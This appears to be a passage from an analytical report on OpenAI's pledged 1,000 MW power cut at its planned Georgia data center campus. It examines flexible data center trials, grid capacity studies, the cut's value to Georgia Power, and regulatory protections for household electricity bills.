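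The mix with 14 protected servers was the hardest, and it is probably the closest to a campus that serves many ChatGPT users. If all the servers drew the same power, cutting the cluster's power use by 25% would require cutting that of the other 18 servers by about 44%.

On 1 May, Conductor paused jobs or gave them fewer chips, without changing the chips' power limits. On 3 May, it lowered the power limits and paused some jobs. The team also measured how power limits affected different kinds of work, and found that most jobs slowed only a little at first and much more as the limits tightened. Pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, slowed more at moderate limits than fine-tuning or inference did. Cutting power may therefore slow OpenAI's work more at a campus that does a lot of pre-training.

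The team ran 33 experiments of three to six hours, with 212 jobs, and every experiment met its targets. One re-enacted a California emergency of August 2020, when a power plant failed during extreme weather. Conductor cut the cluster's power by 15% after the first order and by another 10% after the second.

The conditions were easier than they would be on a working campus. Emerald AI had measured each job's behavior in advance, so Conductor could predict how much power each change would save. The jobs were also small, using freely available models with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest ran on 64 chips. The cluster ran six to eight separate jobs, so the software could slow some and leave others alone. A leading AI company may have tens of thousands of chips or more working on a single training run, which leaves fewer jobs to choose between.

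Colangelo and colleagues also measured the power used by the chips, whereas a utility meters the whole site. If the chips used 70% of a site's power and the rest of the site's use didn't change, a 25% cut in chip power would reduce the site's total by 17.5%.

### A faster cut in London

The utilities in the Phoenix trial asked for a 15-minute ramp, so the trial can't show whether a data center could respond in a minute. A case study on NVIDIA's website, *Emerald AI Showcases How Grid-Flexible AI Factories Unlock Latent Capacity*, nevertheless describes the Phoenix cut as immediate.

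The London trial did test speed. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Conductor ran for five days on 96 newer NVIDIA chips at a site owned by Nebius, a cloud company. EPRI and the British utility National Grid sent it instructions through a web portal, some without warning. Unlike in Phoenix, Conductor did not know in advance when jobs would start or finish.

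In one surprise test, EPRI and National Grid re-created a sudden loss of generation that followed a lightning strike in 2019. The cluster shed about 30% of its load within 40 seconds. In other tests it shed 40% in about a minute. The partners also asked for cuts of 10% to 40% lasting two to ten hours, and sent several orders within one ten-hour period. High-priority jobs ran at almost full speed during the ten-hour cut, while Conductor delayed the flexible ones.

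The evidence that the trial reflected real working conditions is weaker. Williams and colleagues describe the cluster as "operating under production conditions", but according to EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)*, a summary of the institute's research program, Nebius had taken it out of active production for the tests. The jobs resembled commercial work, and some were based on Meta's Llama models, but no paying customers were waiting for the results.

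Descriptions of the trial also differ on how many times the cluster had to respond. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* reports more than 200 simulated grid events. Williams and colleagues report 22 events, which contained more than 200 power targets and limits on how fast power could change. The lower number is a better guide to reliability because targets within the same event are not independent tests.

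Even with the 33 experiments from Phoenix, there are only 55 tests, all without a failure. If the software failed with probability p each time, the chance of 55 successes in a row would be (1 − p)^55, which is still 5% when p is 5.3%. The record is therefore compatible with a failure about once in every 19 requests. Even this calculation assumes that the tests were independent and that a large campus would behave like a small cluster. A utility that plans to build fewer power plants because of a promised cut would want stronger evidence.

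The measured cuts are believable, even though Emerald AI has an interest in good results and both NVIDIA and National Grid have invested in it. National Grid and EPRI chose the London events, and Nebius supplied readings from power meters on the server racks to check the figures reported by the chips. The partners' interests are a bigger concern when they extrapolate, as National Grid did when it said the technology could free more than 2 GW in the UK from the 6 GW of data centers it expects by 2030.

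### Moving requests from Virginia to Chicago

Emerald AI has also tested whether a data center can cut its power by sending users' requests elsewhere. The test used two Oracle sites, in Ashburn, Virginia, and in Chicago, each with 80 chips and a load of 60 kW. During a winter peak on the Virginia utility's grid, the team phased in a limit on the power of the Ashburn chips over 15 minutes and held it for three hours. When the software that distributes requests detected that Ashburn had slowed down, it sent more requests to Chicago.

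In Ashburn the average wait for the first word of an answer grew by about 30 milliseconds, and in Chicago it rose briefly until more chips came into use. Users would hardly have noticed either delay, but the test had no real users. Williams and colleagues write that they moved 10% of "live" traffic, and explain later that a benchmarking program generated the requests. Both sites also ran the same fairly small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, and had spare chips.

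Chicago's power use rose by 3.1 kW, or about 5% of one cluster's load, so the combined reduction across the two grids was smaller than the reduction in Ashburn, Virginia. That is fine when only Virginia is short of power.

Emerald AI has completed six demonstrations with NVIDIA, according to its chief executive, Sivaram (2026), in *Data centers can be good citizens*. Slides hosted by ESIG, an association of power system engineers, list the number of chips used in five of them, including 80 in a separate Chicago test and 144 in Oregon. Those five used 736 chips in total. The slides also list a sixth demonstration, in Virginia, without a chip count. The Oregon test took place in Hillsboro with the utility Portland General Electric and EPRI, according to Latitude Media's *Emerald AI integrates with NVIDIA DSX Flex*.

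### Verrus and the simulated 70 megawatts

Verrus, a data center company that wants to use batteries instead of slowing its computers, reported a much larger figure. In June 2025, it published results for a 70 MW data center with the US government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies. When the utility asked for 35 MW, the batteries supplied it within five seconds and the computers kept running as before.

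The data center was a simulation. In *Vulcan Test Platform*, Vaidhynathan, Prabakar and colleagues (2025) describe connecting Verrus's real control system to a detailed computer model of the site's electrical equipment. The model took its computing load from records published by Google. News coverage made the test sound more physical. Latitude Media's *Verrus successfully demos its flexible data center technology*, for example, described a software platform connected to "70-megawatt infrastructure" at the laboratory. It also reported Verrus's claim that its data centers can cut their grid use by up to 100% within one minute of a signal.

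This was a useful test of the control system. *Could a New Kind of Data Center Give Back to the Grid?* (McDermott-Murphy, 2026) cites an engineer at the laboratory who said that repairs at a remote data center can cost $50,000 to $100,000 a day, so it makes sense to find errors in the code first. But a simulation can't reveal a faulty battery or a badly installed switch. The team also shortened the cut to about half an hour, although it expects real cuts to last four to eight hours. Supplying 35 MW for half an hour takes 17.5 MWh, while eight hours would take 280 MWh.

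Verrus and the laboratory also simulated a complete loss of grid power. The control system moved the site onto batteries in under 30 seconds, and later sent the computers' operator a request to shed low-priority work so the batteries would last longer. To represent the operator's response, the team multiplied the computing load by 0.7. The simulation shows how long the batteries last if an operator sheds 30% of the work, but provides no evidence that an operator can or will do so.

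### EPRI's nine sites and the wait for Aurora

EPRI has organized most of the physical trials through DCFlex, a program it launched in October 2024. DCFlex began with three sites, in Phoenix; Lenoir, North Carolina; and Paris. In Lenoir, Google and Duke Energy set out to test flexible cloud computing. The Paris site tests how equipment copes with grid faults, according to slides by EPRI's Sweeney (2025). The demonstrations were taking place in production facilities, not laboratories, according to the institute's magazine, EPRI Journal (2025).

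In February 2026 EPRI (2026) announced six more sites, including London, the two Chicago tests and a site in Texas where software from LG-backed PADO AI would control both computing and cooling. In Dallas, the partners are comparing a vegetable-oil fuel with ordinary diesel in backup generators. Seven of the nine sites, all except Dallas and Paris, test whether data centers can reduce or move their load, and Emerald AI is involved in five of those seven. Results from Lenoir and the PADO site would be particularly valuable because they would come from software made by companies other than Emerald AI.

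The ninth site, Aurora, would be a much larger test. It is a 96 MW data center in Manassas, Virginia, which NVIDIA is to operate with Emerald AI's software. When the partners presented it in October 2025, they planned to open it in the first half of 2026, S&P Global reported. In September 2026, Sivaram still expected it to start later that year, and EPRI is targeting late 2026 for the test.

A 25% cut at Aurora would reduce power use by 24 MW. That is more than 400 times the cut in London, but OpenAI has promised a cut about 42 times as large as Aurora's. NVIDIA also makes the chips and has invested in the software company, so it has more reason than most operators to accept slower computing to make a test succeed. A smaller pilot with the utility Silicon Valley Power is planned at another NVIDIA data center, in Santa Clara, California.

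### What Google's operations add

Google is the only company in this group that already runs a large demand-response business. Sivaram puts Google's nationwide portfolio at roughly a gigawatt, about the total in the contracts the company has announced with five utilities. Some of Google's cuts may well be larger than any in the published trials.

However, 1 GW is the total amount that utilities may ask Google to cut, and Sivaram doesn't mention how much Google has ever cut at one time. The contracts also cover several grids, which are unlikely to all need help in the same hour. To compare Google's record with OpenAI's promise, an outsider would need to know the largest cut at a single site, how long it took and how often Google fell short.

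The biggest data centers already reduce low-priority computing when power runs short inside the building, according to Vaidhynathan and colleagues, who cite technical papers from Google and Facebook. The companies developed these controls to fit more servers onto the same electrical equipment. The controls could also respond to a utility's signal, although a cut inside a building may last only minutes and a grid emergency can last for hours.

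### OpenAI's part in the tests

OpenAI is not a named partner in any of these trials. But Oracle, which is building Stargate sites with OpenAI, hosted the Phoenix tests and the one that moved requests from Virginia to Chicago, so one of OpenAI's partners has some experience with cutting load. In September 2026, Google, NVIDIA and Emerald AI launched an 18-member alliance to promote flexible data centers. The seven members Sivaram names include OpenAI's rival Anthropic but not OpenAI.

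OpenAI may have tested power limits on its own clusters, and Georgia Power may have seen the results, but no such results are public. Project Camellia can't produce results until its first phase opens, in 2028 at the earliest.

### From 52 kilowatts to 1,000 megawatts

OpenAI's promise is modest in percentage terms. The company pledged to cut 31% of the campus's full load, which is between the 25% cut in the Phoenix trial and the 40% cut in the London trial. The table compares the trials with the promise.

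| Site | Size | Cut | Time to reach it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | About 100 kW of chips | 25%, or about 25 kW | 15 minutes | 3 hours |
| London | 130 kW | 40%, or about 52 kW | About 1 minute | 2 to 10 hours in tests of 10–40% |
| Verrus (simulated) | 70 MW | 50%, or 35 MW | Under 5 seconds | About 30 minutes |
| Aurora (planned) | 96 MW | No result yet | No result yet | No result yet |
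| Project Camellia (promised) | 3,200 MW | 31%, or 1,000 MW | Not public | Not public |

The difference between 15 minutes and one minute looks like a matter of engineering. Conductor took 15 minutes in Phoenix because the utilities wanted a gradual ramp, and it took about a minute in London. On a large campus, the operator would also need storage fast enough to save many training jobs at once, or batteries to cover the delay. Companies already sell both.

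In the press release *Joint test proves GPU-based workloads can be real-time grid resources*, published by Barchart, the server maker Supermicro and its partners announced that AI servers had responded to a full cycle of signals from California's grid operator in under 20 milliseconds. Fast signaling is useful, but it is only part of the process, and the slow part of a large cut is reducing the work safely.

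The number of chips is also partly an engineering problem. The London cluster used about 1.35 kW per chip. At that rate, if Project Camellia used 2,800 MW for computing, it would have about 2 million chips, more than 20,000 times as many as the London cluster. Operators already manage very large clusters by dividing them into groups, each with its own controller. A single training run spread across many groups is harder to slow, but OpenAI could study the problem on an existing cluster long before the Georgia campus opens.

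Other problems may appear only at full size. When a campus suddenly sheds a third of its load, its cooling and electrical equipment also has to adjust, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that large sites will need to coordinate all of these systems. The grid's reaction is also untested, because a 52 kW change is too small for a utility to notice, while 1,000 MW at one connection can move the voltage across a region. A software error would also matter more, because in a controller for the whole campus it could deprive Georgia Power of the entire cut, rather than just stop one small cluster from responding.

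Published trials also have not tested what an AI company does when a cut is expensive. In the Phoenix and London trials, the partners wanted the cuts to succeed and had set aside computers for them.

Data centers have already taken more than 1,000 MW off a grid in seconds, but by accident. The 3,000 MW loss in Virginia, described in Savalia's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), shows that backup equipment can take over a load of that size quickly. It is not evidence that an operator can choose how much to cut, hold the cut for three hours and restore the load gradually. Owens (2026) concludes in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* that rules for data centers have to cover how they behave on the grid, as well as who pays for their connection.

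## How much does it help the grid if a campus can be cut?

At full demand, Project Camellia would add about 2,200 MW to Georgia Power's peak even if OpenAI delivered the whole 1,000 MW cut. The cut would reduce the project's addition to the peak by a little under a third, but the remaining 2,200 MW equals almost 14% of the utility's 2024/25 winter peak.

At Georgia Power's winter reserve target of 26%, serving a firm 3,200 MW takes 4,032 MW of capacity, and serving 2,200 MW takes 2,772 MW. If the utility builds only for 2,200 MW, it avoids paying for the other 1,260 MW of capacity, but it needs the cut on a freezing morning just to keep its planned reserve. If it builds for the full 3,200 MW, it saves nothing on plants, but the cut frees 1,000 MW for other customers in an emergency. In July Georgia Power claimed both benefits, a more reliable system and fewer new plants. It can get some of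 each by dividing the 1,000 MW between them, but it can't count any megawatt toward both.

### How the Duke study measures spare capacity

Much of the case for flexible data centers rests on *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study. The study's lead author, Tyler Norris, said in Latitude Media's *The potential for flexible data centers* that the team began the work after hearing contradictory claims about whether data centers could be flexible.

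Norris and colleagues collected hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, which together serve 95% of the country's peak load. For each one they took the highest summer and winter demand in those nine years as the most the system could serve in that season. They then added a constant new load to every hour and calculated how much of it the operator would have to cut:

Cut = existing demand + new load − past seasonal peak (or zero, if the result is negative)

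Suppose a region's record winter demand is 40,000 MW, and a new customer that wants 2,000 MW must not push the total above that. When other customers use 37,000 MW, the new customer can use its full 2,000 MW. When they use 39,200 MW, it has to cut 1,200 MW. When they use 40,000 MW, it has to cut all 2,000 MW.

The team divided each year's total cuts by the energy the new load would use if it ran constantly. They averaged the result over the nine years and searched for the size of new load at which that average matched a chosen limit, such as 0.5%. Canary Media's *As data centers go up, North Carolina weighs how to handle energy* gives running at half power for 88 hours a year as an example of the 0.5% limit.

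| Energy cut per year | New load, 22 systems | New load, Southern Company | Hours with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 6.4 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 7.7 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 9.3 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

The hours and lengths of the cuts are averages across the 22 systems. In 88% of the hours with cuts, the new load could keep at least half its power.

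The figures for Southern Company, Georgia Power's parent, also cover Alabama and Mississippi. A fully flexible 3.2 GW campus would use up half of the 6.4 GW, and other customers want that capacity too. By April 2026, before the OpenAI deal, 32 large customers had committed to take about 15.6 GW from Georgia Power, according to BriefGlance's *Georgia Power Seeks 2-6 GW Capacity Amidst Rapid Load Growth*. That is far more than the study estimates the grid could accommodate, even at the 1% limit.

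Project Camellia also doesn't meet the study's main condition. Under the formula, a new customer has to cut its power use to zero whenever other customers' demand returns to its old record, but OpenAI has offered to cut by only 31%. The Duke results therefore support connecting the flexible 1,000 MW without new power plants, but not the other 2,200 MW.

### What the estimates leave out

Norris and colleagues didn't model transmission lines, so their method can't detect local bottlenecks. They also ignored how long power plants take to start and how quickly they can change output. They warned that their results "cannot be taken as an accurate estimate" of the load a system can add.

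Transmission matters a lot for a single 3,200 MW site. The lines and substations that serve only the campus must carry its full load for most of the year, so cutting its power use for a few dozen hours does little to reduce the capacity they need. The cuts can save more on power plants and on shared lines that are crowded only at the peak.

Some of the study's simplifications make its estimates too low. The team didn't count the reserves that utilities keep above their highest past demand. It also assumed a constant load, but a real data center's load varies, so the cuts needed would be smaller than calculated.

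Reviewers have mostly objected to how others use the results. Knowledge Problem's *Data Centers, Flexibility, and the Architecture of the Grid*, for example, notes that the 76 GW figure depends on important assumptions, and that a site's flexibility depends on its contracts, workload and incentives. The Duke team had already cautioned that the country would still need new plants and lines. Norris (2025) told Congress the same a month after the study appeared, describing flexibility as a bridge that gives utilities time to build.

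### Deeper cuts than the averages suggest

The most direct test of the Duke result is *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, November 2026). It used a model of the US power system that schedules plants, batteries and power flows between 16 regions hour by hour. The study held the country's plants and batteries at 2024 levels, added up to 150 GW of constant new load, and had the model place that load where it would need the fewest cuts. It priced cuts at $100,000 per MWh so that the model would use them only as a last resort.

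| New load | Energy cut per year | Average hours with a cut | Longest cut in any region | Regions needing a cut deeper than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 GW | Under 0.1% | 2 | 3 hours | 7 of 16 |
| 50 GW | Under 0.1% | 16 | 8 hours | 14 of 16 |
| 100 GW | 0.5% | 146 | 43 hours | 15 of 16 |
| 150 GW | 1.5% | 459 | 137 hours | 15 of 16 |

At about 100 GW, the two studies nearly agree on how much energy customers would give up and for how many hours. But Johnson and colleagues argue that an annual percentage doesn't show what a data center would have to do. A limit of 0.25% could mean one complete shutdown of 22 hours or 175 hours at seven-eighths power, and an operator would prepare very differently for each. At 50 GW, the new load in most regions would have to draw almost no power from the grid for at least one hour, though cuts that deep last about two hours a year on average.

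An operator can meet that requirement by shutting down or by running on its own batteries and generators. If it buys its own equipment, it may just be building the capacity that the utility avoided building. That equipment would run for only a few hours a year, and it might come from the same manufacturers that already can't keep up with demand.

Location made a large difference. Johnson and colleagues put 49 GW of new data centers where developers have announced them, instead of where the grid has the most room. The South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, then needed cuts in more than 550 hours a year. The Southeast did comparatively well because its demand has sharp, brief peaks. These regions are too broad to show how much room the grid has around Effingham County.

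The alliance that Google, NVIDIA and Emerald AI launched in September says flexible operation could fit roughly 100 GW onto the existing grid. Johnson and colleagues consider about half of that practical, even if data centers are ideally located. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, which runs trials of flexible data centers, so they have no obvious reason to play down the idea. They call their figures upper bounds, mainly because their model leaves out power lines within each region. The figures probably are upper bounds, but the researchers also assume that no region had spare capacity in 2024, which lowers the estimate if any region did.

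### The value depends on how scarce capacity is

*Shift or curtail?* (Khanal, Roh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much money flexible data centers would save in PJM's region. It assumes that 30% of data center load must run at all times, operators can move 50% to another hour or place, and they can interrupt the other 20%. This flexibility would reduce the system's annual cost by 0.8% in 2028 and 6% in 2038. By 2038 it would also avoid 44 GW of new gas plants, and about two-thirds of the savings would come from needing less capacity at peaks.

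Being able to cut a campus's power in 2028 could be worth much more than the small saving in the model. In the model, PJM needs hardly any new firm capacity that year, but Khanal and colleagues report that PJM's actual capacity auction for 2028/29 hit its price cap and still fell 6.8 GW short of the requirement.

Avoiding new plants can also raise emissions and electricity prices. In the 2038 model, PJM had fewer efficient gas plants, so its existing coal plants ran more and total carbon dioxide emissions rose by 33%. This result assumes that the coal plants stay open and that PJM has no carbon limit. Johnson and colleagues found that wholesale electricity prices would be 4% higher if the country added 75 GW of load without building anything, and 28% higher if it added 150 GW.

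The first flexible customers are the easiest to accommodate. Evolved Energy Research's *What Data Center Flexibility Really Costs* modeled California and found that these customers could cover rare, steep peaks with cheap equipment such as emergency diesel generators. As more customers connect, the cuts last longer and require more expensive equipment. OpenAI would benefit from being early, but its commitment could become harder to keep if Georgia Power signs many similar contracts and calls for cuts more often under all of them.

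### What would 1,000 MW be worth in Georgia?

A fully dependable 1,000 MW cut would save Georgia Power 1,260 MW of capacity at its winter target, or 1,200 MW at its summer target of 20%. At an assumed $2,000 per kilowatt, which is not the utility's figure, building 1,260 MW of new gas plants would cost about $2.5 billion.

Annual prices are easier to compare with the computing that OpenAI would lose. Khanal and colleagues estimate that capacity in PJM will be worth about $13 per kilowatt a year in 2028, and they use a price of roughly $104 for a shortage. They estimate $92 for South Korea in 2038, when capacity is scarce there. At the two PJM prices, 1,260 MW would be worth $16 million or $131 million a year. Georgia has no capacity market like PJM's, so these figures show only a plausible range.

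If OpenAI made the whole cut by stopping chips, and each chip accounted for 1.35 kW, as in the London trial, a 1,000 MW cut would stop about 740,000 chips. If we also assume that an hour of a chip's time is worth $2, the lost computing would cost almost $1.5 million an hour.

| | 50 hours a year | 200 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity given up | 50,000 MWh | 200,000 MWh |
| Share of the campus's annual use at full demand | 0.18% | 0.71% |
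| Computing lost | 37 million chip-hours | 148 million chip-hours |
| Value of that computing | $74 million | $296 million |
| Value of the capacity saved | $16–131 million | $16–131 million |

On these assumptions, cutting the campus for up to about 88 hours a year is cheaper than building power plants if capacity is scarce. If capacity is cheap, the limit is about 11 hours. At 200 hours, it would make more sense to build the plants or for OpenAI to buy batteries.

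The table probably overstates the loss, because OpenAI can slow chips instead of stopping them and can postpone some work at little cost. But an hour on the newest chips may be worth much more than $2. The comparison also leaves out what OpenAI gains by connecting earlier. How much of the saving would reach households depends on how regulators set rates.

### Can Georgia Power count on the cut?

The 1,260 MW figure assumes that the cut works every time, for as long as the shortage lasts. A winter cold snap would be the hardest test, because a freeze can produce a morning and an evening peak for several days in a row. The Duke averages of about two hours include even very small cuts, and in the Sun Belt most of the hours tend to fall in summer, but Georgia Power keeps its larger reserve for winter.

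In a two-day freeze with two four-hour peaks a day, Georgia Power might ask for 16 hours of cuts. OpenAI could postpone some computing after the first call, but a campus that normally runs at full demand has no idle machines to help it catch up between peaks. The backlog would grow with each call, and some of the postponed work would become urgent. Khanal and colleagues argue that a credible agreement has to limit the depth and length of each interruption, how fast power can change and how soon another interruption may follow. Georgia Power needs to know those limits before it can decide how many power plants the cut replaces.

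The value also depends on how much power the campus would otherwise have used. Suppose Georgia Power forecasts that Camellia will draw 2,500 MW at the winter peak. An agreement that limits the campus to 2,200 MW in an emergency would reduce demand by only 300 MW. If planners subtracted the full 1,000 MW from their forecast, they would expect the campus to draw 1,500 MW when it was entitled to 2,200 MW. They would be 700 MW short, or 882 MW with the reserve. This mistake is easy to make because Georgia Power (2026) adjusts its forecast for the risk that large projects fall through or shrink.

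Any penalty for ignoring a request would also have to be large, since stopping the chips could cost OpenAI about $1.5 million an hour.

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, doubts that data centers there would reliably cut their use when asked. Luminary Strategies, a newsletter whose author advises Emerald AI, summarized the monitor's objections: customers in effect choose whether to cut, penalties are weak, and data centers are being built for 99.999% reliability. The monitor also modeled 20 GW of new data centers in PJM. According to Latitude Media's *Is data center flexibility a regulatory fiction?*, existing customers would pay an extra $396 million a year if all of the new data centers took part in demand response, and $5.48 billion if 10% of the load opted out.

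The jump is so large because the monitor assumed that the missing 2 GW would push PJM's capacity market into shortage prices. Georgia Power's customers don't face that risk. The utility also says it will be able to reduce the power it delivers to OpenAI, while PJM can only ask a customer to use less. If Georgia Power can enforce the cut from its own control room, the value of OpenAI's computing matters much less.

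Even then, a single fault at the site could prevent the whole cut. At the 26% target, Georgia Power's reserve for its 2024/25 peak would be about 4,200 MW, so a complete failure to cut would use up almost a quarter of it. The system could probably cope if nothing else went wrong, but severe cold can disable gas plants on the same morning.

A cautious planner would at first count only part of the 1,000 MW. If the planner counted 70%, for example, the cut would replace 882 MW of capacity. Georgia Power could raise the share as the campus passed tests in real winter conditions.

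### Has Georgia Power planned fewer plants?

Georgia Power said in July that it can build fewer plants, but it didn't give a figure in megawatts or name a plant it will cancel or postpone.

The utility set out most of its building plans before it announced the contract on 22 July 2026. When regulators approved its 2025 resource plan, it expected demand to grow by about 8,500 MW over six years, according to Georgia Power's *Georgia Public Service Commission approves plan to meet the energy needs*. In December 2025, regulators approved about 9,900 MW of gas plants, batteries, and batteries paired with solar. In April 2026, the utility asked for permission to seek bids for another 2,000 to 6,000 MW that it could call on when needed, in place by the end of 2033, BriefGlance reported.

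Possible demand by the winter of 2028/29 also grew in the first quarter of 2026, rising by 2,100 MW to 23,600 MW, according to Georgia Power's *Q1 2026 Large Load Economic Development Report*. Many of the projects included in that total may never open. PSC staff had warned in the December case that much of the requested capacity rested on speculative forecasts, according to Mondaq's *Georgia Public Service Commission approves Georgia Power's major generation expansion*.

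These filings came before the OpenAI contract, so they can't show that Georgia Power reduced its plans in response to it. They also don't show whether the utility has counted the 1,000 MW at all. The next demand forecast could settle this if it lists the campus's expected peak with and without the cut. The bidding round offers another check. A saving of 1,260 MW would be almost a third of the round's 4,000 MW range, so Georgia Power should be able to identify it when choosing a final amount.

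The company is still preparing to build a great deal. In November 2026, its parent was considering a $100 billion spending plan that includes natural gas and nuclear power (Lutz, *Southern Co. eyes $100B spending plan*, 2026). Some of the new gas capacity may be near OpenAI's site. A proposed expansion of Plant McIntosh, in Rincon, could add two combined-cycle units, an efficient type of gas plant (Effingham Herald, *Friday Public Hearing to Address Data Center Power Plant Expansion*, 2026).

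Georgia Power's statement could still be true, since the utility might have planned to build even more without the cut. But the PSC may soon press it to say how much more. The commission is about to have its first Democratic majority in 30 years, and the new members want to challenge the utility's spending on gas plants, according to Canary Media's *New Dem regulators plan to take on Georgia Power’s data center gas*. They could ask which of those plants Georgia Power would no longer need if OpenAI kept its promise.

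## Will Georgia households pay for the campus or gain from it?

Georgia households will gain if OpenAI and the state's other big data centers pay more than it costs to serve them, and lose if they pay less. Georgia Power and PSC staff have agreed on protections that make a loss less likely. But the public can't see what OpenAI will pay. The best-known benefit, $15 a month for a typical household, applies only from 2029 to 2031, and bills could still rise in those years.

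### How one customer changes everyone else's bills

A hypothetical utility has a million identical households and fixed costs of $1.2 billion a year, so each household pays $100 a month toward them. To serve a new data center, the utility has to spend another $300 million a year on plants and lines. The table shows the effect on households, leaving out fuel.

| Data center's yearly payment toward fixed costs | Left for households | Monthly cost per household |
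|---|---|---|
| No data center | $1,200 million | $100 |
| $400 million | $1,100 million | $92 |
| $300 million | $1,200 million | $100 |
| $200 million | $1,300 million | $108 |
| Nothing, because it left after the utility built the equipment | $1,500 million | $125 |

Anything the data center pays above the $300 million of new costs helps cover equipment that the utility already had. Southern Company's *Georgia PSC approves plan to deliver savings for electric customers* (2025), a press release from Georgia Power's parent, says this effect helped make the current three-year freeze on base rates possible.

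New plants often cost more than old ones, which customers have already partly paid off. A data center that pays the same rates as existing factories could therefore pay less than the cost of the plants built to serve it. The last row of the example is the worst for households, and Georgia's special rules mainly address that risk.

### The rules for customers of 100 MW or more

Georgia Power itself asked for the rules. In December 2024, it told the PSC that it had 19,900 MW of committed and possible projects in its pipeline, many larger than 100 MW (Georgia Power, 2024). Some might never use the power they had asked for, and others might leave before paying for the equipment.

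The commissioners approved the request unanimously on 23 January 2025. The new rules let Georgia Power require minimum bills, longer contracts and financial security from customers that expect to need 100 MW or more at one site. Contracts could run for 15 years instead of five, according to Athens CEO's *PSC Approves Rule to Allow New Power Usage Terms for Data Centers* (2025). The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Approving Revisions to Georgia Power Company’s Rules and Regulations* also requires the utility to use its new discretion in a way meant to keep every cost of adding these large customers off other people's bills. But the rules did not change the rates that data centers pay, as the Atlanta Journal-Constitution noted.

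The Georgia Public Service Commission gave more details in a second order in April 2025. Under the *Order on Georgia Power Company’s Revision to Rules and Regulations*, a large customer pays the regular rates for the power it uses or its minimum bill, whichever is higher. Georgia Power is supposed to set the minimum high enough to recover what it spends on generation and transmission for that customer.

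Suppose a data center has a minimum bill of $20 million a month. If its regular charges come to $25 million one month, it pays $25 million. If half its servers are off and the regular charges fall to $12 million, it still pays $20 million. If it leaves with ten years remaining on its contract, it owes 120 months of minimum bills, or $2.4 billion. Collateral, such as cash or a letter of credit, secures that debt.

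The commission can raise the regular rates later, and each contract must require the customer to pay them. The commission can't change the minimum bill in the same way. If Georgia Power's new gas plants run over budget, the commission can recover the extra cost from a busy data center through higher rates, but not from one that is nearly empty or has left.

A minimum bill protects households only if Georgia Power calculates it correctly. In April 2025 the PSC's staff called the utility's method reasonable in concept, but they did not yet have a calculation they could reproduce, so they kept the right to check each contract and object if the minimum was too low.

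### How the contract passed without a vote

Georgia Power submitted the unsigned OpenAI contract on 15 July 2026, which started a 30-day review. Under the April 2025 order, a contract takes effect if staff don't object in that time. If staff do object, the commissioners then have 30 days to act, and the contract goes ahead if they do nothing.

PSC staff had let all six earlier contracts through. But on 13 August, a day before the deadline, the PSC's director of utilities, Tom Bond, told commissioners about this one: "Unless the company agrees to certain changes, staff would file an objection," according to AJC (2026). Georgia Power replied that the contract had strong financial safeguards and that it supported the staff's review.

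Two of the five commissioners wanted a larger role in the review. Peter Hubbard asked staff to object until the contract had better financial protections, and said he was uncomfortable leaving the review to staff. Alicia Johnson, whose district includes Effingham County, agreed that the commissioners themselves had to understand the deal. Jason Shaw, the Republican chairman, said he would not interfere with the staff.

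Later that day, Georgia Power agreed to treat 27 July as the filing date, which moved the deadline to 26 August. A PSC spokesman said the change gave the utility time to supply more information, The Current GA reported. Hubbard doubted that 12 days would be enough for the changes he wanted and called the contract "a big, risky bet".

Patty Durand, founder of Georgians for Affordable Energy, was suspicious of the new date, which fell one day before the next meeting of the PSC's energy committee. She asked The Current GA why Georgia Power was so concerned with "disempowering commissioners". The extension gave staff time to win concessions, but it also meant that the committee could discuss the final terms only after the contract had taken effect.

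Staff and Georgia Power filed their joint statement on 26 August, roughly an hour before the deadline, according to Kann and Swartz. Staff wrote in it that they did not object. The next day, Georgia Power's Haswell described the contract as "deemed approved". That is more precise than the news reports that the commission had approved it, because the commissioners voted for the rules in 2025 but never voted on OpenAI's contract.

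### What Georgia Power promised if a data center leaves

The joint statement, which the Georgia Public Service Commission (2026) filed as document 228126, strengthened the protection against early departures. If a data center ends its contract early, Georgia Power will not ask customers below 100 MW to cover the shortfall. Georgia Power must also tell the commission within 15 days of receiving the data center's notice. The promise covers every data center whose contract went through the 2025 process, including those with one of the six earlier contracts.

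Georgia Power and the staff calculate the shortfall for all the large data centers together. They start with the forecast cost of serving the whole group and subtract what its members have paid and expect to pay over their initial contracts. Then they subtract exit payments and anything the utility earns or saves, for example by selling the unused capacity to a new customer or canceling plants it no longer needs.

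Because of this pooling, a data center leaving can hurt households even if Georgia Power keeps its promise. Suppose the utility expects to spend $10 billion on serving several data centers and to collect $12 billion from them. The extra $2 billion would hold down other customers' rates. Then one data center leaves, which reduces expected payments by $3 billion, but it pays $1.5 billion when it goes. The group still brings in $10.5 billion, so there is no shortfall, but other customers' gain has dropped from $2 billion to $500 million.

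The definition also uses the forecast cost of serving data centers instead of the actual cost. If a plant costs $500 million more than Georgia Power forecast and the data center that needed it leaves, the shortfall doesn't clearly include that $500 million. Other customers would then have to rely on the broader rule of January 2025, which requires Georgia Power to protect them from any of the costs.

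Bankruptcy raises a similar problem. The parties subtract exit payments that a customer owes as well as those it has made, so the wording doesn't specify who covers a debt that Georgia Power can't collect. Enough collateral would largely solve this, but the amount OpenAI must post is not public.

The commission decides who covers any remaining shortfall, and it may charge other large customers. If it doesn't, Southern Company's shareholders would presumably absorb the loss. Staff and Georgia Power say this arrangement is enough to protect everyone else. It is a real improvement, since the utility couldn't ask households for the money without breaking a written commitment. But a later commission would have to enforce that commitment, possibly 15 or 20 years from now.

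### What does $15 of "downward pressure" mean?

Georgia Power also agreed to put at least $15 a month, or $180 a year, of "downward pressure" on a typical household's bill in 2029, 2030 and 2031. In December 2025, it had promised $8.50 a month.

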